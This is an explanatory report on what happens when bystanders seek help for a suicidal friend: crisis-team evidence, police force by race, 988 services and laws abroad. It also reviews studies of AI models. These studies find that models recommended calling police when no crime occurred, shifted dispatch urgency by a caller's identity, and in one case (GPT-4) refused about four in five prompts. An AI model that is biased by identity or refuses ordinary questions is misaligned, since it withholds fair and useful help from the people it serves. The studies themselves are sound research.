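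Most of the arrests CAHOOTS prevented were not for crimes. Oregon police record involuntary mental health holds as arrests, and these account for 15 of the 24 points. Holds for intoxication account for another 5. For someone worried about a suicidal friend, the most useful finding is that people were much less likely to be detained if CAHOOTS came. Given the Pennsylvania research on borderline cases, that may have been good for them, but the Eugene study doesn't show what happened to them afterward.

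In Eugene, contrary to the objection about safer calls, dispatchers were sending CAHOOTS to people who were especially likely to be held involuntarily. This hid most of the team's benefit. A simple comparison of calls with and without CAHOOTS shows an arrest rate only 3.7 percentage points lower with the team, and makes the team appear to increase involuntary holds.

But police officers also came to about 60 percent of the extra CAHOOTS visits, so a bystander who got the team for a friend could still have brought police who frightened him. On calls that both attended, the police arrived first 88 percent of the time, typically to check for danger, and CAHOOTS stayed for a while after they left. Davis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in arrests to these joint calls. Their results therefore support adding a crisis team to a police response more strongly than replacing the police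 with one.

The researchers also compared calls that came in when the vans happened to be free with calls at the same hour of the week when they were busy. Arrests fell by only 4.5 points per team visit when a van was free, which could be due to chance. About half of these visits went to people who would otherwise have had no response at all. Such a visit may greatly help someone in distress, but it doesn't reduce arrests, because no police officer would have come anyway.

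Over three decades, CAHOOTS staff handled many calls about suicidal people. The best study of their work can't show whether fewer of these people died as a result, because deaths were too rare in the data. Use of force was also too rare to tell whether CAHOOTS changed it.

#### Durham and New York

Durham's HEART program provides newer evidence and a direct comparison between types of response. Since June 2022, 911 callers there can get a clinician on the phone, a visit from an unarmed team of three, or a visit from a clinician paired with a police officer. Call-takers ask scripted questions, and software turns the answers into a code that determines whether a call qualifies for HEART. Ba and colleagues compared how outcomes changed for qualifying calls with how they changed for calls that never qualified, such as reports of suspicious activity.

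On calls that HEART answered, arrests fell by 2.8 percentage points from 5 percent, and crime reports fell by more than half. Calls for backup rose by 4.1 points from 3 percent, mainly in the first months. HEART also reached people sooner than police had, so the long waits in Eugene aren't inevitable. The improvements came from the phone clinicians and the unarmed teams. When a clinician went with an officer, the results looked much like those of an ordinary police response.

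Ba and colleagues' argument that the automated codes prevent dispatchers from picking safe calls for HEART is only partly convincing. The code determines whether a call qualifies, but in 2024 police were still answering about 2,000 qualifying calls a month, compared with just over 500 for HEART. Staffing, working hours or someone's judgment must have determined who answered each call, and the safer ones may have gone to the unarmed teams. The poor results for clinicians paired with officers may also reflect harder calls, since they are sent to suicide attempts and calls involving weapons. The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

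The benefits in Durham were also smaller for mental health crises than for problems such as trespassing, so the headline figures probably overstate how much an unarmed team would help the friend in the example.

New York City's B-HEARD program, which sends medics and mental health workers to some 911 calls, doesn't seem to have been tested in a controlled study of this kind. Davis and colleagues note that the city's mayor has since proposed a program like CAHOOTS.

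Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that crisis teams reduce arrests and, in Eugene, involuntary holds. None of them seems to have tracked whether people later attempted suicide, so the claim that the teams save lives is plausible but untested.

### Why teams close

CAHOOTS stopped operating in Eugene in April 2025 but continues in Springfield, according to the National League of Cities. It closed in Eugene for lack of money. The city's contract had covered only part of the service, and University of Oregon's *Eugene's CAHOOTS subject of upcoming forum* (2025) described a "budget crunch" that month. Davis and colleagues estimate that expanding CAHOOTS saved the public more than it cost, but such savings don't necessarily go to whoever funds the service.

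Linnaea and Herbert write that after the closure, Eugene residents made fewer calls for welfare checks relative to Springfield, and more of those calls per resident ended in arrest. They interviewed people who now hesitate to ask for a check because they know police will come. They argue for bringing back the CAHOOTS model and don't include the underlying figures, but a rise in arrests is what one would expect from the earlier study.

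Other teams have closed because of how insurers pay. In Montana, Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, pays teams only for the time they spend on calls. It doesn't pay for the time staff spend waiting between calls, although a team needs staff waiting if it is to respond at once. Teams in Great Falls and Billings recently shut down, leaving six in the state. Missoula's team costs $1.4 million a year and gets about a fifth of that from Medicaid. It is $250,000 short even with help from local taxpayers. The manager of Bozeman's team told WVTF he was confident it would stay open through the next fiscal year, but he wasn't confident beyond that.

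California came close to a much larger retreat in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom proposed making crisis teams an optional benefit of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, from 2027. An enhanced federal contribution was due to end in April 2027, and counties that kept their teams would have had to make up the difference. Davis Vanguard reports that the Steinberg Institute, which campaigned against the plan, estimated the cost to counties at $150 million to $200 million a year. San Diego County's teams cost about $24 million a year and have answered more than 32,000 calls since 2021, according to KPBS's *San Diego behavioral health leaders warn state cuts will harm school crisis*. The county said it would have to cut other mental health services to keep the teams fully funded.

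California's legislature rejected the idea in its June budget plan and set aside $125 million for crisis teams, according to RCRC's *2026-27 State Budget Package Highlights* (2026), a summary for rural counties. The final deal was smaller. CSAC's *2026 Budget Act Budget Action Bulletin* (2026), from the state association of counties, lists $42 million to keep the benefit until 30 June 2027, about three months after the extra federal money runs out. Talks about long-term funding will continue, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

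Congress could prevent that gap by passing the 988 Crisis Response Act, which Representative Kim Schrier and three colleagues introduced on 3 September (*Congresswoman Schrier Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Bolster 988 Mental Health Crisis Response*, 2026). The bill would permanently have the federal government pay 85 percent of Medicaid's costs for crisis teams, and extend that rate to crisis call centers and to places where people can stay while a crisis passes. It would also authorize $100 million in grants to start or expand teams.

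At NRI's average cost, $100 million would fund about 200 teams for a year, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The permanent 85 percent rate would probably do more, because counties could hire people without worrying that the funding would end. But it would help only where Medicaid pays for crisis teams, and in 2024 just seven states were using the federal option Congress created for this purpose in 2021.

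### The same request at 3 a.m.

If the friend in the example sends his text at 3 a.m., an assistant might advise the bystander to ask for a crisis team. How much that advice helps depends on where the friend lives and whether he is still talking.

In a city with a 24-hour crisis team, such as Columbus, calling that team can be the right advice. If the person in crisis answers the phone, has no weapon, hasn't hurt themselves and is willing to see someone, a clinician and a peer support worker could come to their home that night. Someone calling from another state should use the team's direct line instead of 988. The visit might take an hour or more to arrange, so someone should stay on the phone with the person.

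The same team may be of little use if he has stopped replying, because it may not do welfare checks, and a clinician can't force the door if he doesn't open it. The team would then have to call the police, an hour after the bystander could have.

In a town with a 12-hour team, the advice recommends the right kind of help, but he may not be able to get it right away. If he needs help at 3 a.m. and the team starts at 8, he has to wait five hours. That could be fine if he isn't planning to act and a friend or relative can sit with him. The bystander can call 988 with him now and phone the team when it opens. If he can't stay safe until morning, he needs the same response as he would in a town without a team.

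In a county with no crisis team, a bystander may spend twenty minutes looking for one to call. If they ask a 911 dispatcher for a crisis team, the dispatcher will probably send police, and the bystander may wrongly tell the friend in crisis to expect a counselor. If the friend is uninjured and willing to wait, he would be better off if the bystander called 988 and found someone he trusts to go over.

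If he has hurt himself, he needs an ambulance in all three places. If he hasn't, the bystander can ask whoever answers the call whether a team can go to his address now, how long it will take, and whether it will still come if he doesn't answer the door.

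## Race, disability, immigration status and gender identity

Whether a bystander should call the police may also depend on the friend's race, disability, immigration status or gender identity. Police use force on Black people in mental health crises out of proportion to their share of the population. There is also good reason to expect extra danger for autistic, deaf and transgender people, and for immigrants who could be deported. But usable figures seem to exist only for race, and even those don't show how much the risk of a single police visit differs by race.

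### Race

When MindSite News and its partners at Northwestern University counted non-fatal force after mental health calls in 16 cities, they also compared the race of the people involved with each city's population. Thirteen of the cities supplied data on race. In all but Cincinnati, Black people made up a larger share of the force incidents than of the residents. (The article also gives the number of cities with a disparity as 13, which doesn't fit its account of Cincinnati.)

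| City | Period | Black share of residents | Black share of force incidents | Rate compared with other residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | August 2020 to August 2024 | 27% | Two-thirds | 5.4 times |
| Portland, Oregon | 2017 to 2020 | 6% | Almost a fifth | Almost 4 times |
| Stockton, California | 2015 to 2023 | 13% | Almost a third | About 3 times |
| Minneapolis | 2008 to 2023 | 19% | More than a third | More than 2 times |
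| Buffalo | 2012 to 2023 | 32% | More than 40% | More than 1.4 times |

The last column follows from the two before it. In Chicago, two-thirds of the incidents is a ratio of 2 to 1, so the calculation is

(2 ÷ 1) ÷ (27 ÷ 73) ≈ 5.4.

Cincinnati's records show 37 uses of force from 2015 to 2021, all against white people. Such a uniform result may reflect how the department recorded race.

Like Laniyonu and Goff's ratios for mental illness, these compare residents, not visits, so they also reflect how often people call 911. In Chicago, a large majority of mental health calls came from mostly Black neighborhoods on the South and West Sides. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 percent of the city's calls concerned Black people. The ratio per call would then be

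(2 ÷ 1) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) ≈ 1.3.

Officers would still use force more often on Black people, but the disparity would be much smaller than 5.4. MindSite News doesn't give the rate of force per call by race, which is the figure a bystander would want.

The extra calls are also part of the problem. Amy Watson, a professor of social work who has studied crisis response in Chicago, told MindSite News that some people on the South Side had nowhere to go in a crisis except a police station, while people on the largely white North Side had other options. She also thinks people who want to avoid the police put off asking for help until the situation is dire. If she is right, some Black people in crisis meet the police later and in a worse state, which would raise the risk of force even if officers treated everyone alike.

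The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings is weaker evidence of a racial difference than MindSite News's comparison suggests. Of the 2,053 people killed who had shown signs of mental illness, 336, or about 16 percent, were Black men. MindSite News compares this with Black men's 7 percent share of the US population, which makes them look more than twice as likely to be killed. But police shoot far more men than women of every race, so the fair comparison is with Black men's share of American men, which is about 14 percent. If nearly all of the 2,053 were men, Black men were about 16 percent of the men killed, only slightly more than their share of American men. The true gap could be larger if police and reporters are less likely to mention mental illness when the person killed is Black.

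Brian Dunn, a civil rights lawyer in California, says these encounters go wrong when officers see a threat, draw their weapons and shout orders. The person in crisis is too frightened to follow them, and the officers take this for resistance. Distrust of the police can start the same escalation. Kabira Yakini, the Louisville woman whom officers threw to the ground after a Facebook Live video, is Black and had campaigned against police mistreatment for more than a decade. She refused to leave with three white officers because she feared she would die in their care.

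In Miami in March 2023, Denise Armstrong called the police for help with her son Donald, a 47-year-old Black man in a mental health crisis. He was holding a screwdriver and didn't follow orders, though he lifted his shirt to show that he had no other weapon. His mother begged the officers not to shoot. They shot him at least six times on her porch, leaving him paralyzed from the waist down. Dream Defenders, whose office was four streets away, runs a crisis team for the mostly Black neighborhood of Liberty City. The team responds without police and handled 116 crises in 2023. It might have refused this call because of the screwdriver, or been off duty. Still, the team's phone number would be more useful to a parent in her position than a general warning about race and the police.

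### Autistic, deaf, immigrant and transgender people

Most of the evidence on these groups comes from individual cases and testimony. People who had been suicidal, and others in the field, told Saltz and Leibowicz that sending emergency responders is often fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. These accounts can't show how much higher the risk is for any one group.

Officers judge danger partly by whether someone obeys them. An autistic person may freeze, keep moving their hands, or back away from the noise, and a deaf person won't hear the order. Daniel Meltvedt, whom police shot in Irvine, was autistic, according to his father. MindSite News reports that a federal investigation of the Louisville police found a long history of assaults on people with disabilities. Neither example shows how often police harm disabled people, and no national figures seem to exist for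 autistic or deaf people.

Officers on a welfare check can misread silence from a deaf person, who may not know anyone is there. In *Case v. Montana*, the Supreme Court counted the lack of any answer among the officers' reasons for entering the home. If the caller tells the dispatcher that the person is deaf, officers can text the person or flash a light at the window before they conclude that the person is unconscious.

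If police arrest an immigrant during a mental health crisis or welfare check, the arrest could begin a deportation case. Jails send the fingerprints of people they book to the FBI, which shares them with immigration authorities. An ambulance ride to a hospital normally involves no fingerprints. Under section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the federal government can also authorize local officers to carry out some immigration enforcement. Nobody seems to have measured how often a welfare check leads to deportation.

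Federal agents sometimes respond to 911 calls. *Family of a man shot by agents responding to a 911 call* (Kim, 2026) reports on one such case and on deaths caused by federal agents in Maine, Texas and Tennessee. A family that has heard about these cases may hesitate to call, even when someone is bleeding, though the cases don't establish that immigrants in a mental health crisis are especially likely to meet federal agents.

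There also seem to be no good figures on what happens when police visit transgender people in crisis. The danger of doing nothing is better documented. KFF Health News cites a 2023 survey in which roughly half of transgender and nonbinary young people had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with about 39 percent of LGBTQ young people overall. When police do visit, they may have a name or sex that doesn't match the person at the door. The bystander can prevent this confusion by explaining the mismatch to the dispatcher, but that may reveal to the police, and perhaps to relatives in the house, something the friend had kept private. Giving the name the friend answers to is often enough.

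### 988's option for LGBTQ youth

For almost three years, LGBTQ people under 25 could reach specially trained counselors through 988 by pressing 3, texting "PRIDE" or using the online chat. KFF Health News reports that the service received nearly 1.6 million contacts from October 2022, out of about 16.7 million to 988 overall, and that monthly contacts reached records in May and June 2025.

Sugg's *LGBTQ+ youth crisis hotline is reinstated in the US* (2026) reports that SAMHSA gave notice on 17 June 2025 that it would close 988's option for LGBTQ+ youth, and closed it a month later. The agency said the money had run out and that it would no longer "silo" these callers. It kept the separate option for veterans. The Los Angeles Times' *988 crisis line restores LGBTQ+ youth specialized support* (2026) notes that SAMHSA's announcement referred to "LGB+ youth," omitting the T for transgender,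 a few months after an executive order requiring federal agencies to recognize only two sexes.

Young people could still call 988 and talk to a general counselor. The Trevor Project, the nonprofit that had handled about half of the option's contacts, also kept its own line open, NPR (2025) reported. It began training general 988 counselors in California and Illinois to help LGBTQ callers, according to The Advocate's *Trump ended the LGBTQ+ youth suicide lifeline*.

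The effect of the closure is hard to measure. KSAT's *Removal of LGBTQ+ option from 988 hotline* (2026) describes the strain on crisis centers in Texas, where 988 calls rose 35 percent, from 18,916 in December 2024 to 25,511 in December 2025. But calls had also grown by 26 percent the year before. State officials had no data on how many calls used to go to the LGBTQ service, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from its closure.

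In early 2026, Congress ordered SAMHSA to bring the option back and set aside $33.1 million for it (Watermark Out News, *988 restores crisis services for LGBTQ+ youth*, 2026). The law also requires training for the counselors and a way to route young LGBTQ people to them. SAMHSA replied that it had to do this in line with the executive order (The Advocate, *Trump administration confirms it’s restoring LGBTQ+ youth crisis line*). The nonprofit that runs 988 then limited applications to crisis centers already active in the network. This shut out the Trevor Project, which was inactive only because the government had closed the service it worked on (WTOP News, *988’s LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch this year*, 2026). In late August, the plan was still to relaunch the service without the Trevor Project (Wise, *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project*, 2026).

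The 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth reopened on 30 September 2026, but it is less clear how it will serve transgender callers. The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked, the federal health department referred to "gender ideology extremism" in its answer. The Advocate's *California approves 988 crisis line funds for LGBTQ+ youth* (2026) reports that California had already approved money that could pay for a state version if the federal one excluded transgender people. A bill to make the federal option permanent is still before Congress.

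An assistant should look the option up before mentioning it, because its training data may be out of date. A model whose information on 988 predates July 2025 may recommend the option with no record that it ever closed, while one trained during the following year may describe it as discontinued.

Counselors on this option also follow 988's safety policy, so a call can still lead to a police visit. For a young person whose main fear is the police, Trans Lifeline's promise not to call them matters more than the counselor's training.

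### Whether identity already changes what models advise

The best-known test of when AI models recommend calling the police comes from *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), which used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home security cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Paid annotators recorded what the person in each video was doing, whether it was day or night, and the person's gender and skin tone. The researchers then showed frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

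About 39 percent of the videos showed a theft or break-in. Gemini never said that a crime was happening, and Claude said so 12 percent of the time, but both recommended calling the police in about 45 percent of cases. When the video showed no crime, Claude recommended it 43 percent of the time, Gemini 38.5 percent and GPT-4 about 12 percent. All three recommended it more often when there was a crime, though the difference was small for Claude.

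Jain and colleagues found no clear sign that darker skin led to more recommendations to call the police. The neighborhood did seem to matter, although the models weren't told where the videos came from. After adjusting for the activity, time of day and other factors, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 was 31 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police in an all-white neighborhood than in one with no white residents. For Gemini the difference was 16 points. In a more realistic comparison, between neighborhoods that are 80 and 30 percent white, the differences are half as large, at about 16 points for GPT-4 and 8 for Gemini. Claude's difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

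These estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without those adjustments, among videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighborhoods (65 percent) than elsewhere (52 percent). GPT-4 refused to answer about four times in five, so its result is based on only 257 videos. The companies have long since replaced all three models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

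In the closest follow-up, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to act as a police dispatcher and assign simulated 911 calls one of five levels of urgency. They wrote 15 pairs of calls that differed in only one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. They told the models to judge only what had happened and whether anyone was in danger.

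Identity details made little difference when a call was clearly urgent or clearly trivial, but they changed the urgency level the models chose when the seriousness was unclear. Signs of being Muslim, such as a hijab or a name, had the largest effect, followed by gender and then race. The effect sometimes went against the stereotype, so a model could treat a call as less urgent because of the detail. Guey and colleagues repeated each call 30 times but used settings that make a model's answers almost identical each time, so their 19,800 answers provide much less evidence than 19,800 independent answers would.

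None of those calls concerned a mental health crisis. But such details had an effect in ambiguous cases, and a single alarming text from a friend who has stopped replying is similarly ambiguous, which is a reason to test bystanders' questions in the same way.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations changed with the patient's race, income, housing or LGBTQ identity without a medical reason. One task was to decide whether the patient needed a mental health assessment, which is closer to what a bystander would ask than the questions in most of this research.

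How the user writes can matter more than whom the question is about. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or make the description more emotional or more hesitant. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians on about 92 percent of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the description was more emotional or colloquial. To check that the rewriting hadn't changed the medical facts, the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the rewrites, and two smaller models lost 13 or more. The physicians' votes defined the correct answer, which favors them in the comparison with the models, and all five models tested are now old. Still, a frightened bystander is likely to write emotionally, and that shouldn't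 determine whether the police are called.

No study seems to have asked current assistants about a suicidal friend while changing only the friend's race, disability, immigration status or gender identity. Existing tests make it plausible that the advice would change, but don't show in which direction.

### Whether an assistant should adjust its advice

The argument for adjusting the advice is that if an unneeded police visit harms some people more than others, the same advice isn't equally good for everyone. If a bystander writes that a friend is undocumented and terrified of the police, that is relevant, and an assistant that doesn't take it into account will seem to have missed it.

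The difference this should make to the decision to call 911 is small, though. Earlier, an unneeded visit that did a fiftieth of the harm of a missed emergency gave a threshold of about 2 percent. If the visit would do this friend twice as much harm, the threshold becomes

(2/50) ÷ (2/50 + 1) ≈ 3.8 percent.

So the extra danger changes the answer only when the chance that he needs emergency help is between about 2 and 4 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely from a text message. If he has said that he is hurt, the chance is far above 4 percent and the bystander should call.

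Comparing the risks of death leads to the same conclusion. Even if police were three times as likely to kill this friend as the highest estimate for visits in general, a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will die tonight without help would still be almost nine times the chance that police would kill him.

Some of the same groups also have a higher risk of suicide. The Trevor Project estimates that LGBTQ young people are more than four times as likely as their peers to attempt suicide, and Saltz and Leibowicz list transgender youth and American Indian and Alaska Native communities among those at higher risk. For these groups, an unneeded police visit may do more harm than average, and a real emergency may also be more likely, so group membership alone doesn't show whether the assistant should be quicker or slower to recommend 911. If it were slower for everyone in these groups, some people who needed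 an ambulance wouldn't get one.

Guessing someone's race makes matters worse. An assistant might infer it from a name, a dialect or a zip code, and any of these can mislead. The assistant also learns far more about the user than about the person they're worried about, so a Black woman worried about a white colleague could get advice that reflects her race instead of his. She wouldn't know that the assistant had guessed, so she couldn't correct it.

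An AI could give everyone identical advice. This would treat people with the same emergency alike, and researchers could check it easily, since any change in the advice when the person's race is changed would be a fault. But taken literally, it means ignoring a bystander who says their friend is deaf, which officers need to know before they shout through the door.

Another design is to adjust the advice to facts the user volunteers, which makes the answer more useful without guessing. If the friend is deaf, the bystander should tell the dispatcher. If he is 19 and gay, pressing 3 may get him a better counselor. If he fears deportation and isn't hurt, it is worth taking a few minutes to look for a crisis team that comes without police. But people who don't think to mention such facts get a worse answer. The facts may also influence how urgent a model judges the case to be, as they did in Guey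 and colleagues' test.

The assistant could instead give everyone the same information about risk and let the bystander decide how it applies. It might say that a 911 call often brings police, that police disproportionately use force on Black people in crisis, and that the bystander should tell the dispatcher about anything that could stop the friend from hearing or following orders. The assistant then doesn't have to guess anything about the friend, and people who wouldn't have raised the subject still get the information. But the answer is longer, and a white bystander with a white friend may wonder why race has come up.

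Combining the last two designs seems best, as long as the threshold for calling 911 stays the same for everyone. Facts the bystander volunteers should change whom they ask for and what they tell the dispatcher, but a friend who is bleeding needs an ambulance whatever his race or immigration status. The general information must also be accurate. "Five times as likely" would be wrong, because the Chicago figure compares rates per resident, not per visit.

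Nobody seems to have tested whether hearing about these risks makes bystanders ask for better help or stops them from calling at all. Until someone does, an assistant should first tell people to call for an ambulance and then give the information about police.

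## The same advice outside the United States

Advice to ask the police for a welfare check assumes that the police will agree to go and that attempting suicide is not a crime. The police in England may decline, and in about two dozen other countries the person they visit may have committed an offense by attempting suicide.

### England, where police may decline to go

England has deliberately cut back police visits to people in mental health crisis through a policy called Right Care, Right Person, under which police assess each request before sending anyone. The UK government's *National Partnership Agreement*, which police and health leaders also signed, says officers should respond to a mental health incident only to investigate a crime or when there is a "real and immediate risk" of death or serious harm. Otherwise, health or social care staff are meant to help. The agreement promises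 the public mental health advice at any hour through 111, the National Health Service (NHS) number for urgent but non-emergency care. For an injury, a bystander calls 999 and asks for an ambulance.

The agreement isn't law, and each chief constable decides how much of the policy to adopt, according to a minister's reply to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Forces that follow the national advice apply the policy to worried callers first. The College of Policing's *Baselining and evaluation criteria* sets out four phases, starting with "concern for welfare," which covers calls about a friend who has gone quiet.

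The agreement aims to end police welfare checks below the threshold only when the person is already in contact with a mental health service, which could presumably check on them instead. That aim doesn't cover the friend in the example if he has never seen a mental health worker. But Norfolk Constabulary's *Right Care Right Person policy* lists welfare checks in general among the calls it covers, so a local force may apply the threshold to him anyway.

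The threshold comes from human rights law. According to the College of Policing's *Legal overview RCRP*, English police generally have no common-law duty to protect people from harm, unless they have taken responsibility for someone or created the danger. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires them to take reasonable steps when there is a real and immediate risk to life.

A "real and immediate" risk can be lower than the phrase suggests. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court found such a risk to a psychiatric patient whose chance of suicide an expert had put at 5 percent on the day she went home and 20 percent two days later. "Immediate" meant present and continuing, not about to happen within minutes. But the hospital knew her history, and a call handler who has heard one text message knows far less about the person at risk.

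Weightmans' *Is it the police’s role to respond to mental health incidents?*, a law firm's review of the policy, quotes a coroner's May 2025 warning to Durham Constabulary after a death. Police had refused to attend even though a relative told them there was a real and immediate risk to life. The coroner also thought that the advice to contact mental health services overlooked the limits of the local crisis team. Repeating the legal test to the call handler isn't enough, so the bystander should give the facts that meet it, such as a past attempt, a plan, or a message that reads like a goodbye. The bystander should also call back if anything changes, because police are supposed to keep reassessing the risk under the agreement.

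A refusal matters even more if nobody has a key. English police may force entry without a warrant to save life, but paramedics have no such power and usually need police or firefighters to open the door. But a police visit to the friend's home is less likely to end in a psychiatric hold than it would be in the United States, because officers can't use section 136 of the Mental Health Act, their main power of emergency psychiatric detention, inside someone's home. They need a magistrate's warrant to remove him for assessment.

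The evaluations contain much more about police time than about people in crisis. The government's evaluation, published in December 2024, estimated that the policy saved about 370,000 police hours a year across five forces, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. That averages 74,000 hours per force, or roughly 40 full-time officers. Local Government Lawyer's *Report on ‘Right Care, Right Person’ approach shows capacity limitations* reports that the same evaluation found health and social care services lacked the capacity to take over. Community Care's *AMHPs voice safety concerns over police withdrawal from mental health incidents* reports that the staff who assess people for detention were worried about safety.

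*Police need better coordination on mental health emergencies, study shows* (Jacques, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers observed officers in two forces and interviewed more than 70 people. They found that police still attended a significant number of mental health incidents and that poor coordination between agencies hindered care. In Humberside, where the policy began, York St John University's *Report on small scale evaluation of RCRP in Humber* drew on only 16 interviews with professionals and noted that nobody had yet evaluated service users' experience. None of these findings shows whether deaths rose or fell.

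Most English police officers don't carry guns, so an unneeded visit probably does less harm than in the United States, and weaker evidence should be enough to justify asking for one. But English police are also more likely to refuse to come, and advice that focuses on the danger of armed officers would not prepare a bystander for that.

### Canada, where the numbers look the same

Canadians also call 911 in an emergency and 988 about suicide, but Canada's 988 is separate from the American service. It opened in November 2023, takes calls and texts in English and French, and connects people with Canadian responders. Someone in Toronto who dials 988 about a friend in Buffalo, New York, reaches the Canadian line, which may have no way to send help across the border. Assistants can easily miss this because both countries use the same number. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce an assistant's answer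 that gives "988 in the US and Canada" as if it were a single service.

Police wellness checks carry much the same danger in Canada as in the United States. In June 2020, a former boyfriend who was worried about Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman in Edmundston, New Brunswick, asked the local police to check on her. An officer went to her apartment at night and shot her dead. He said she had come toward him with a knife. Prosecutors decided not to charge him. Like the bystander in the example, the caller was somewhere else and was relying only on messages.

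Later that month, relatives of Ejaz Choudry, a 62-year-old man with schizophrenia in Mississauga, Ontario, called a non-emergency line for medical help. Paramedics came but asked for police because he had a knife. Officers went in through the balcony door and killed him. As in the Philadelphia and San Diego cases, the family had asked for help other than the police.

Canada has no official national count of deaths in police encounters. The broadcaster CBC built a database, *Deadly Force*, and counted 461 fatal encounters from 2000 to 2017. About 70 percent of the people who died had mental health or substance use problems. Like the American figures on who dies, this percentage doesn't show how risky a single call is.

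Toronto has an alternative to the police, the Toronto Community Crisis Service, which began as a pilot in 2022 and has covered the whole city since 2024. It sends out unarmed crisis workers at any hour, and callers can reach it through 911 or through 211, a line for community services. The Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, the hospital that leads Canada's 988, evaluated the service for the city and found that it received 6,827 calls in its first year. Of the calls that 911 transferred, the service handled 78 percent without police involvement.

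That figure is encouraging, but as in the simpler American comparisons, dispatchers had already picked out calls that suited an unarmed team. Knowing the phone number is still very useful to a bystander. If the friend lives in Toronto, is unhurt and will talk to someone, asking 211 for the crisis service is much better advice than requesting a welfare check. In Edmundston, 211 may only be able to suggest local services.

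### France, where a doctor decides who goes

In the United States and Canada, callers usually dial one number for every emergency. France has separate numbers in addition to a general one, including 15 for medical emergencies and 17 for police, so the number a bystander chooses has much more effect on who comes. Someone who calls 15 about a medical emergency, such as a suicide attempt, reaches the ambulance service's medical dispatch center. A call-taker notes the address and the problem, and then a doctor on duty can question the caller and decide whether to give advice, send an ambulance, or send a mobile hospital team.

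France also has a national suicide prevention line, 3114, which has operated around the clock since 2021. Nurses and psychologists answer, and they take calls from worried relatives and friends as well as from people in crisis.

So an American assistant's instruction to call the police would send a French bystander to the wrong service first. Police may still come if the person in crisis has a weapon or the medical crew can't get in safely. Even without police, a medical response can end in an involuntary hold. French law allows involuntary psychiatric care at the request of a relative or someone else who already knows the person, supported by medical certificates, so a doctor might ask a bystander who knows the person to sign the request.

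### Where attempted suicide is a crime

A 2023 policy brief by the World Health Organization (WHO) found that at least 23 countries treat suicide or attempted suicide as a crime. This is the most widely used count, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) still cited it in 2026 when it updated its *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019).

A newer list, in UnitedGMH's *Towards Care, Not Punishment* (2025), a guide from the charity United for Global Mental Health, has 24 countries:

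- in Africa: The Gambia, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda
- in Asia and the Middle East: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Brunei, Jordan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- in the Caribbean: the Bahamas, Grenada, Saint Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago
- in the Pacific: Papua New Guinea and Tonga

WHO's list includes Kenya but not Afghanistan or Trinidad and Tobago. The difference is partly due to timing. Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2025 that the offense was unconstitutional, but The Standard's *KNCHR wants Parliament to speed up suicide law repeal* (2026) reports that Parliament still hadn't repealed it in September 2026. IASP warns that police could keep enforcing the law until Parliament repeals it. In Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone, the offense comes from inherited English common law, so it doesn't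 appear in the penal code. A campaign by LifeLine International, a network of crisis lines, reached 52 by including countries where the law is unclear.

Pakistan would bring the count to 25. It repealed its law against attempting suicide in 2022, but the Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws for conformity with Islam, struck down the repeal on 18 May 2026, according to Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026). An appeal is pending, and such rulings normally don't take effect until the appeal is decided, so police may not be able to use the offense yet. An assistant whose training data ends in 2025 would say with confidence that Pakistan had decriminalized suicide attempts, and might not mention any legal risk.

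In countries where attempting suicide is a crime, a call to the police can be a report of a crime. Most of these countries allow one to three years in prison, a fine, or both. Bangladesh allows up to a year. In 2022, Jordan went against the trend in most countries by introducing a penalty of up to six months for attempts in public places. According to WHO, police in some countries may also take the person's fingerprints and record a criminal history, which can later make it hard to get official documents or a job. Campaigners in Saint Lucia learned from officials that only the police responded to suicide distress calls, and that they treated them as a criminal matter.

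The friend can be detained even if nobody calls the police. According to IASP, people who survived suicide attempts in countries such as Ghana and Kenya have described police officers at their hospital beds and detention while they were still unwell. *Criminalising suicide*, in The News, reports that psychiatrists who campaigned for Pakistan's 2022 repeal said the old law required hospitals to involve the police. UnitedGMH quotes a Ghanaian member of parliament who said, before the country's 2023 repeal, that nobody was ready to report a suicidal relative because the relative would be imprisoned as well as injured.

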